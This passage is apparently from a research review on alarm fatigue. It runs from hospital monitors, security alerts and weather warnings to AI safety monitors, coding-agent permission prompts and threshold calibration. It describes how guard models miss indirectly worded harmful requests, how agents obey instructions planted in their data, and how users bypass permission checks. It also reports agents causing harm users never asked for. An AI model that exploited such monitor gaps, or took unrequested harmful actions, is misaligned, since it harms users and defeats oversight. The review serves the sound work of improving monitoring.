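Roulston and Smith proposed raising the warning threshold to regain people's trust. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested this with 388 students and included 354 in the analysis. On each of 60 simulated nights, students decided whether to salt a town's roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above 20%. A computer aid recommended salting at a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half the students also saw the probability of freezing. The last two columns give the expected cost per night of the students' decisions.

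| Aid's threshold | False recommendations | Freezing nights the aid caught | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 38 of 56 (68%) | 18 of 18 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| **20%** | 29 of 45 (64%) | 16 of 18 | $1,050 | $991 |
| **30%** | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 of 18 | $1,033 | $994 |
| **40%** | 8 of 15 (53%) | 7 of 18 | $1,042 | $997 |

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students followed the advice less when 68% of recommendations were false than when 64% were. LeClerc and Joslyn consider the effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Distrust may not fully explain the effect, because the aid with the 10% threshold also gave worse advice. Salting at a 10% to 20% chance of freezing loses money on average.

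Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on compliance or on the quality of decisions. Compliance fell again at 40%, perhaps because the aid missed most freezing nights at that threshold. These results are evidence against Roulston and Smith's proposal, although the experiment covered only a narrow range of precision.

Showing the probability helped more than changing the threshold. At the 20% threshold, it reduced the expected cost by $59 a night and made students more likely to follow the advice. Even so, people used the advice badly. Every group that had only advice averaged a higher cost than the $1,000 they would have spent by salting every night. LeClerc excluded students who salted every night, because doing so would have guaranteed some of them a cash prize.

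Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared recommendations with probabilities more directly. In each of 100 rounds, players either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. When the cost was 75 tokens, taking the risk was usually best, and players should have paid only when the chance of loss was above 75%. In the rounds where they should have paid, 88% of choices were correct when players saw only the probability, 62% when they saw only a recommendation, and 82% when they saw both. In the rounds where taking the risk was best, players did slightly better with recommendations (86% correct) than with probabilities (81%). Each condition had 30 players.

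Players became less likely to follow unusual advice as wrong forecasts accumulated, and this effect was larger for bare recommendations. Bolton and Katok suggest that a recommendation conveys false certainty, so an error damages its credibility more. Explaining how they calculated the recommendations helped little. Their count of false alarms includes forecasts that were wrong in either direction, so the result mixes the effects of false alarms and misses.

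Both experiments support graded alarms, which show how likely a threat is instead of only sounding or staying silent. Manzey and colleagues also recommend them where people can't check an alarm. So an AI monitor that passes on a calibrated score would help reviewers decide how seriously to take each alarm and which to read first.

Very low probabilities may have the opposite effect. In one of LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. A reviewer who sees "0.1%" beside an alarm may likewise dismiss it, even if the developer deliberately set the threshold that low. LeClerc proposes telling people how much higher the odds are than usual. If the base rate is one in 100,000, a 0.1% chance is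 100 times the usual one. He warns that such comparisons can make people too cautious.

### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on people who supervise AI agents. It concerns the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. These prompts ask the user to approve a command before the agent runs it. In auto mode, an automated check approves or blocks commands instead.

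A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

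| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, because the testers rejected just 5% of the commands that the check missed.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This resembles the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, except that these testers missed 83% even early on. If they had stopped 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%.

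Fatigue may not explain the decline either. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomly assigned how many prompts came before the dangerous one. If it didn't, testers who approved prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, and the later figure would then reflect their haste rather than fatigue. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in the later group.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do serious damage. But people who know someone is evaluating them may pay more attention than usual. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use, but most of those prompts are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't show how many dangerous commands users would catch.

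The comparison also lacks false alarm rates. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected or how many the check would have blocked in the same sessions, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to response bias.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in finding a large gap. The check's 89% also depends on which commands the researchers chose. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an outside study, tested the same check on other tasks. The check blocked few dangerous commands on one benchmark, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The testers' low score is harder to dismiss, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the sample was large.

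### Distrust, overload and rarity

People can miss a real threat because they distrust the alarms, because they are overloaded, or because they see real threats so rarely that they may not expect one. Most of these experiments weren't designed to separate the three explanations, but comparing the experiments helps to do so.

Distrust and overload seem to do the most harm together. In the drone experiment, busy pilots with no aid detected 92% of failures, and pilots who weren't busy detected all of them even with an unreliable aid. Detection fell to 42% only when pilots were busy and their aid gave false alarms. Manzey and colleagues similarly found that students who could check alarms began to ignore the least reliable ones only after receiving an extra task. A developer may therefore be able to accept many false alarms if reviewers have enough time and a quick way to check them.

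These laboratory experiments hardly address the separate problem of how rare threats are. Half of Dixon and colleagues' trials contained a failure, and half of Wiczorek and colleagues' images contained the target. Even in Manzey and colleagues' lowest-precision groups, about 5% of containers were faulty. Reviewers who require stronger evidence because they expect few threats will miss more of them, even if they trust the monitor and have plenty of time.

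Anthropic's study comes closest to testing the effect of rarity, because each tester saw one planted command among many routine prompts. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so distrust that built up during the session can't explain those approvals. They may have expected every prompt to be harmless and stopped reading them, perhaps because of habits from other work. They may have read the command without understanding it, or understood it and not cared. Recording how long each prompt stayed on the screen, and asking testers afterwards what they had approved, would help distinguish these possibilities.

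Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt shows a command but not its effects, so a short, routine-looking command may run a script that contains anything. Reminding people of the danger may not be enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who knew of security incidents involving AI agents did not approve actions more carefully.

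If reviewers miss real threats because they rarely see them, planting harmless test threats might help by showing them threats more often. Higher precision or a lighter workload will not make real threats more familiar.

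## Alarms in hospitals, security centres, weather services and coding tools

Hospitals, security teams and weather services have dealt with frequent false alarms for decades. Their records include real emergencies, months of exposure and rare threats, which most of the experiments lacked. But nobody randomly assigns nurses or analysts to work with alarms that are often false, and often nobody knows which alarms were real, so cause and effect are harder to establish.

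### Patient monitors

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every alarm from 461 patients in five intensive-care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The bedside monitors produced 2.56 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. These audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

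Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms about dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Drew and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, so alarm precision was about 11%. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the electrode readings, produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

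Most of the true alarms needed no response either. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping. Of these, 502 were true, but 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the remaining 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, so a nurse who dismissed all 3,861 alarms would have been right more than 99% of the time. The 12 episodes were all life-threatening and occurred in six patients. Five of the six died, three of them with orders not to resuscitate.

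Many of the false alarms could have been avoided without missing more emergencies. One patient's heart rate hovered around 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130, and nobody raised the limit. Together with repeated alerts about an irregular rhythm the staff already knew about, this produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on. Drew and colleagues also found that monitors misread weak or noisy signals when another electrode gave a clear reading. Using that reading would help the monitor distinguish emergencies from harmless signals, so it could reduce both false alarms and missed emergencies.

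Drew and colleagues did not record how nurses responded. They cite a death, widely reported in 2010, in which several low-heart-rate alarms sounded before a patient's cardiac arrest and nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. US regulators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. One case can't show how often such deaths happen, or whether fewer alarms would have prevented this one.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward. The researchers then timed how long nurses who were out of the room took to check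 on a potentially critical alarm, and compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0–29** | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
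| **30–79** | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| **80 or more** | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses responded more slowly at every step. On the ward, they answered half of the alarms from the noisiest patients about as quickly as any others, but left a quarter of them for nearly an hour. An average would hide this pattern, and the slowest responses matter most in a rare emergency.

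The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the patients' condition. For example, a child who moves a lot may set off many alarms and also be obviously well, which would give the nurse good reason not to hurry. The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, probably from just a few children.

A larger study by the same group did adjust for such factors, and the effect disappeared. As Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports, the researchers filmed the care of 100 children by 38 nurses. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or one in 235. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time, but several other things did:

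| | Typical response time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm** | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| **Nurse with one patient** | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| **Earlier alarm had needed intervention** | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if none had |
| **No family in the room** | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |
| **Less than a year's experience** | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more |

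Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses use such cues to judge whether an alarm is likely to be life-threatening. If so, the average response is slow partly because nurses follow the threshold rule, hurrying when the evidence is strong or when nobody else is there to notice a problem. The difference between nurses with one patient and those with several is consistent with limited time mattering more than disbelief.

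The two studies don't rule out alarm fatigue. Nurses who have worked for years with alarms that are 99% false may have slowed down long before the filming began, and a count over two hours would not detect that. Experienced nurses did respond more slowly, but this may have been because they were better at recognising harmless alarms. Real emergencies were too rare for either study to measure how quickly nurses responded to them. Neither Drew's study nor Bonafide's 2015 study shows that false alarms measurably slow responses to true events, although Conklin and colleagues cite both as evidence for this. Drew and colleagues didn't time responses, and nearly all the responses that Bonafide and colleagues timed on the ward were to alarms that needed no action. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that the size of the link between alarm load and fatigue is still unknown, and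 that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

### Removing alarms from hospital wards

Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, tested whether patients were better off with alarms by reducing or removing them on 18 wards in Melbourne. The alarms, mostly pressure pads on beds and chairs, alert staff when a patient who might fall starts to get up. All the wards began with their usual practice. In randomly chosen months, pairs of wards then switched to using either fewer alarms or none.

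Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted that the alarms would have to prevent at least two falls per 1,000 bed-days to justify their cost, staff time and disturbance. The wards had about ten falls per 1,000 bed-days at the start, so the committee was willing to accept up to a fifth more falls in exchange for fewer alarms. Few organisations state the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats so openly.

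| | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 bed-days | Upper confidence limit | Within the committee's margin of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer alarms** | 0.22 | just under 2.00 | Yes, barely |
| **No alarms** | 0.90 | 3.68 | Uncertain |

Patients on wards that aimed for no alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often. The trial found no significant difference in falls between any of the conditions, but the estimates were imprecise, and wards often used more or fewer alarms than planned. Only 29 of the 45 monthly observations in the "no alarms" condition had none.

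The main weakness of these alarms may be that help arrives too late, rather than low precision. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 52% of activations were false, a much smaller share than for the heart alarms in San Francisco. But in the same research, nurses who weren't already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive, by which time a patient may have fallen. The trial therefore provides little evidence about alarms for cardiac arrest, where a response after a minute can still save a life.

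### Security operations centres

Analysts in a security operations centre review alerts from software that watches a company's computers and networks, which is much like reviewing alarms from an AI monitor. Real attacks are very rare among these alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

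That is one alert in 10,000. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI in which analysts reported that 83% of their alerts were false positives. If the other 17% had all been attacks, attacks would have made up a share of alerts 1,700 times as large as in the measured centre. The two figures come from different places, and Vectra sells products that promise to reduce false alerts, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what people mean by a false positive.

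*99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study by Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues, found that security analysts often complained about alerts that had correctly detected something, such as an unusual login or a network scan, which turned out to have a legitimate explanation within the organisation. Conklin and colleagues cite the study to support the point that analysts rationally learn to ignore whole classes of alert that harmless local behaviour explains. Raising the threshold may not remove such alerts, because the software has detected the activity correctly and with high confidence. Filtering them out requires more information about the organisation.

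The same habit creates blind spots. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole categories of alert, skim the queue by severity and rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. An attacker who knows which activity looks routine can imitate it. Workload adds to the problem. The teams in Vectra's survey received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

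Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, and the decline in analysts' accuracy over a shift. If Q(t) is accuracy after t hours, the last of these is

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t).

Turan had to assume this curve for reviewers of AI agents. Ndichu and colleagues support it for security analysts mainly with practitioners' reports and analysts' impressions from the interviews. The field therefore still lacks the measurement that would distinguish tired analysts from analysts with too little time.

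Evidence that AI can relieve the burden is also thin. Only a small share of the 87 core studies in the survey tested a system in a working security centre. Most used public benchmarks or simulations, where the mix of alerts can differ greatly from real traffic. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that researchers train a filter on older alerts, test it on newer ones, and report how much it shortens the queue at a fixed miss rate.

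Even this is hard because attacks are so rare. Suppose a filter removes 90% of alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones. If one alert in 10,000 was real beforehand, about one in 1,100 is real afterwards, so analysts have far fewer alerts to read, but almost all of them are still false alarms. A team with the average load in Vectra's survey would need 17 months, and about 2.3 million correctly labelled alerts, to collect the 230 real attacks needed to confirm a miss rate below 1%. Attacks that nobody discovered would still be counted as harmless.

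### Weather and bushfire warnings

Weather services have the clearest evidence that false alarms may lead to deaths, but also the most disagreement. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. Other researchers have called it a myth that false alarms make people ignore later warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

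*Crying Wolf* (Mackie, 2011) reviews this literature and finds that sceptics of warning fatigue often contradict themselves. John Sorensen called the effect a myth in 1993, but he argued that false alarms do not always weaken later warnings, which implies that they sometimes do. Joseph Reser wrote in one paper both that there was little evidence for warning fatigue and that repeated cyclone warnings can lead to complacency. Peter Sandman, who studies risk communication, at first considered the effect weak because people understand that a false alarm is a much smaller problem than a disaster without a warning. Three years later, writing about influenza pandemics, he considered it a serious problem.

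The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which can reveal a small change in behaviour across many storms but not its cause. Areas with many false warnings might differ in other ways, such as having storms that are harder to forecast, and a statistical comparison can adjust only for recorded differences. Surveys and interviews cover people's beliefs and intentions, so they may miss a short but fatal delay in taking shelter.

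People who seem to ignore a warning may be checking it. Mackie describes how people look at the sky, feel the wind and ask their neighbours before deciding what to do, and how those who carry on with their day have often still paid attention. Experiments have found that the cry-wolf effect nearly disappears when people can check an alarm quickly. A family may be able to see smoke from a bushfire but has little chance of checking a tornado warning at night.

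Whether a warning seems false also depends on the kind of hazard. Forecasters can track a cyclone, but bushfire warnings usually go out on hot, dry, windy days when there is no fire. If no fire starts, a resident may conclude that the warning was wrong, although it correctly described the danger. A warning can also seem false because the response to it drives the threat away. Mackie recounts a version of the fable in which the wolf is real each time, but the villagers' noise scares it off before they see it. An AI monitor can create the same impression if attackers give up once they learn it is there.

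### Permission prompts for coding agents

Users of Claude Code answer millions of permission prompts, but unlike the other alarms here, most of these prompts don't indicate that anything looks dangerous. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and it described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August the approval rate had risen to 97%. Anthropic notes that users, by contrast, rejected 39% of plans, the outlines of work that Claude Code presents before starting a task.

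A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Let π be the share of prompts that contain a dangerous command, H the share of dangerous commands that users reject, and F the share of harmless ones that they reject. Then

approval rate = 1 − F − π × (H − F).

If one prompt in 1,000 asks users to approve a dangerous command, users who catch every dangerous command will have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than users who catch none. A 97% approval rate therefore shows little more than that users reject about 3% of harmless commands. To measure how many dangerous commands users would stop, researchers need to plant some, as Anthropic did in its experiment with paid testers.

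The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer commands that users disliked. The contrast with plans is also inconclusive. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which they are well placed to judge, but rejecting a command requires them to understand what it would do to their computer. Still, the 39% shows that the same users will object when a question is worth their time.

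Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, but if they are shares of rule-writers, only about a quarter of all users did. 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

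Allowing an agent to do anything may be reasonable in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, because there is little to lose. But a person who approves one harmless Python script and then allows all Python programs has also approved any harmful script the agent might write later.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is consistent with users approving harmful actions. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. A model rather than a person graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, which may not be typical of either mode.

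Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the number of prompts is only part of the problem. They say that a user of a coding agent has to supervise it while pursuing a goal, and becomes less familiar with the code as the agent writes more of it. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If they are right, fewer prompts would give people more time for each decision but would not restore the understanding they need to make it. Most of their evidence on declining skill comes from other uses of AI and older kinds of automation, so it is still unclear how quickly the skills of people who supervise agents decline.

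### How the settings differ

| | Alarm precision | Workload | Feedback on decisions | Who suffers from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care** | 11% for dangerous heart rhythms | 187 audible alarms per bed per day | Fast, at the bedside | The patient |
| **Children's ward** | About 1% actionable | Often several patients per nurse | Fast, at the bedside | The patient |
| **Security centre** | About 0.01% in one centre | Thousands of alerts a day | Slow, and sometimes none | The company and its customers |
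| **Weather warnings** | Varies by hazard | Occasional | Within hours or days | Mostly the person warned |
| **Coding agent** | Unknown, probably very low | Dozens or hundreds of prompts a day | Fast for deleted files, slow for leaks | The user, an employer or third parties |

Someone who ignores a tornado warning risks their own life, so they have a strong reason to keep listening despite false alarms. Nurses and security analysts protect other people and have less personal reason to respond, although professional duty and fear of blame partly make up for this. Analysts who review alarms about the misuse of an AI service are in the worst position. Like security analysts, they face a high proportion of false alarms and a heavy workload, and the victims of a missed threat may be strangers who never learn that there was an alarm.

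Feedback affects how well people can learn which alarms to trust. A nurse who enters the room usually finds out at once whether the patient is in danger, and evidence from the children's hospital suggests that nurses use this experience to tell urgent alarms from others. An analyst who closes an alert about a stolen password may not find out for months whether the alert was real, and if an attack is never discovered, closing the alert will look correct.

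In three of these settings, people also change which alarms they receive. Drew and colleagues note that clinicians sometimes silence alarms without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. Security analysts suppress categories of alert, and programmers write allow-rules. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. When a developer lowers a monitor's threshold, users may therefore switch off part of the monitor, which will then miss any threat that part would have caught. Tests that leave every alarm switched on will not count those misses.

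## Tests of whether AI monitors keep a chosen error rate

A monitor may not make errors at the rate its developer chose. A developer who wants to flag 1% of harmless traffic has to set the threshold using past examples, and new traffic may score differently. Tests from 2026 suggest that developers can keep the false alarm rate near its target if they set the threshold using traffic similar to what the monitor will see, but keeping the miss rate near its target is much harder.

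### Conformal risk control

Schirmer and colleagues choose thresholds by a method called conformal risk control. Their monitor scores each step of a model's output for safety as the output appears. A step can be a word, a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation. The monitor raises the alarm, and can stop the output, at the first step whose score falls below the threshold.

To hold the false alarm rate at 5%, a developer could proceed as follows:

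1. Collect labelled outputs like those the monitor will see, and keep the harmless ones, say 99 of them.
2. Record the lowest safety score in each.
3. Sort these 99 scores and put the threshold at the fifth lowest, so that the monitor would have flagged four of the 99.

If the next harmless output comes from the same source, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The monitor flags the output only if that score takes one of the bottom five places, which has a 5% chance. This reasoning works for any score, including a badly calibrated one.

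A developer can cap the miss rate in the same way, using harmful examples. With 99 examples and a cap of 5%, the developer sets the lowest threshold at which the monitor would have missed no more than four.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the developer might have collected, so the rate for a single set can be higher. In this example, the actual false alarm rate has a 44% chance of being above 5% and a 5% chance of being above 9%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the budget with a chosen level of confidence but needs more examples. For a 5% budget, the averaged version needs only 19 harmless cases, but Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that 95% confidence in staying within that budget requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, none of which raises an alarm.

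Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on maths solutions and on harmful conversations, and false alarms stayed within the budget. The number of threats the monitor caught depended on the score. A classifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful outputs, while a general-purpose one, tested on a different set of conversations, never caught more than 80%.

### The price of fewer misses

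Schirmer and colleagues tested the miss-rate cap only on wrong maths answers. The miss rate stayed within the cap, but a low cap led to many false alarms, especially with the stronger of two models, which solved 90% of the problems.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the same trade-off for harmful requests. Karne had a language model write versions of 647 such requests that differed in how openly they stated their aim. The model Gemma 4 answered far more of the indirect versions than of the blunt ones. The table covers the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their bluntest form but answered in a milder one, and gives the share that each monitor let through.

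| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WildGuard** | 87% | 51% | 23% | 11% |
| **Qwen3Guard** | 100% | 71% | 30% | 25% |
| **Activation probe** | 98% | 75% | 38% | 27% |
| **Llama Guard 3** | 98% | 93% | 85% | 79% |

Lowering WildGuard's threshold enough to cut its misses from 51% to 11% produces ten times as many false alarms. In a service with a million exchanges and ten threats of this kind, the lower threshold would catch about four more threats and raise about 90,000 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 22,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

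Karne's main finding is that, with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, all seven monitors caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. For indirect versions of the requests, the share was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large. A monitor adds little by catching a request that the model would refuse anyway, so the usual hit rate overstates its value. The likely cause of this overlap is that models and monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. At the same threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions but only 15% of the most indirect versions of the same requests.

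Judging answers against the original wording of the requests, two automated graders agreed that Gemma had given at least one harmful answer to 86% of the 344 requests. Human annotators rated nearly all of the answers they checked as harmful. This suggests that the indirect requests were not just milder versions of the originals.

### Thresholds on new traffic

Conformal risk control assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Changing the source of the traffic can break this assumption even without an attacker. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations.

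For a monitor that handles heavy traffic, this doubles or triples the number of false alarms. Resetting the thresholds on the new collection restores the 1% false alarm rate but increases misses. After the reset, WildGuard let through 75% of the 344 requests, up from 51%, and Qwen3Guard let through 96%, up from 71%.

The gap can be much wider when developers choose a threshold on curated test data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions. One detector, which reads a model's activations, then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it protected.

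An average error rate can also hide much higher rates in some cases. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests a probe on every ordered pair of 20 subject areas, with a threshold set for 5% false alarms in the first area of each pair. The median false alarm rate in the second area was 7%, which many developers would accept, but it was at least 26% in the worst one in twenty pairs. The probe still ranked cases nearly as well as before, so its ROC curve would have shown little sign of the problem.

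A monitor that raises no false alarms during calibration can still raise many on new cases. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guardrails that compare texts for similarity. The chosen threshold raised no alarms in 192 harmless calibration cases, which would put the true false alarm rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence if new cases were similar and independent. On harmless tasks with new wording and new source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. The higher threshold also reduced correct detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

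A monitor's training sometimes causes the difference between old and new cases. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings and again set its threshold to flag 1% of WildChat prompts. It flagged 0.7% of a separate set of harmless prompts, but 16% of the same prompts rewritten in indirect wording, because it had seen indirect wording only in harmful requests. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training reduced the 16% to 1.1%. The monitor still caught 89% of the indirect harmful requests that Gemma answered, up from 24% before any of this training.

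Despite these failures, false alarm rates can sometimes be controlled. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, adjusts a security model's scores after each retraining so that a given score always corresponds to the same false alarm rate. On one held-out dataset, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% for a target of 0.01%. A target of 0.1% therefore gave a rate between about 0.098% and 0.102%.

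*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) also reports false alarm rates close to a 5% target when the calibration and test prompts came from the same source. But at that rate, the hit rate ranged from 6% to 86% depending on the type of probe.

### Target and actual rates for agent monitors

Gao tested activation probes in four settings, two of which involved AI agents. For each setting, Gao chose thresholds that should keep false alarms below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then applied them to new cases. In the table, a hit is a correct prediction of the event in the first column.

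| Event the probe predicts | Cases without the event used for calibration | False alarms and hits, 5% target | False alarms and hits, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-stakes request** | 69 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| **Refusal by the model** | 372 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| **Agent obeys a planted instruction** | 100 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| **Web agent fails its task** | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

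In the first two settings, the false alarm rate stayed within its target and was sometimes far below it. When the rate is far below target, the monitor misses threats it could have caught while staying within the target. With only 69 calibration cases, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate had to be set at the highest score among them, and the probe missed half of the high-stakes requests.

The third setting used AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. At the 10% target, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, nearly twice the intended rate. Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, so a difference between the tasks is a better explanation than chance. At the 5% target, the probe caught only two of the 38 cases in which the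 agent obeyed the hidden instructions.

Each AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. A developer who had calibrated on single attempts would have had more false alarms, because an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt gives about a 40% chance of at least one over ten attempts.

For the web agent, Gao's rule set no threshold because 23 cases were too few for either target. Without a threshold, the monitor never raises an alarm, so a dashboard would show no false alarms.

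Finer calibration may help thresholds work in new settings. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents' tool calls, with a 2% violation budget, and calibrates separately for each field of a call. When calibrated on three sets of tools and tested on a fourth, this method stayed within the budget in all 24 combinations of model and tools. A version with a single overall budget did so in 12.

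### The false omission rate

A developer may care less about the share of threats that get through than about how safe the passed traffic is. The false omission rate is the share of passed cases that are threats. It is the counterpart of alarm precision, and like precision it depends on the base rate. With base rate π, miss rate m and false alarm rate F,

false omission rate = π × m / [π × m + (1 − π) × (1 − F)].

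A monitor that misses 10% of threats and flags 1% of harmless cases has a false omission rate of 9% when half of all cases are threats, but only about one in a million when one case in 100,000 is a threat.

Messoudi and Mansar cap this rate with a statistical test called Learn Then Test. The developer lists candidate thresholds in a fixed order before looking at the calibration data. For each threshold, the developer counts the cases that would pass and the threats among them, then calculates the probability of finding so few threats if their true share were equal to the cap. The developer approves the threshold if that probability is 10% or less, and stops testing at the first threshold that fails. The developer then uses the approved threshold that passes the most cases. With a cap of 5%, a threshold needs at least 45 passed cases for approval if none is a threat, or 77 if one is.

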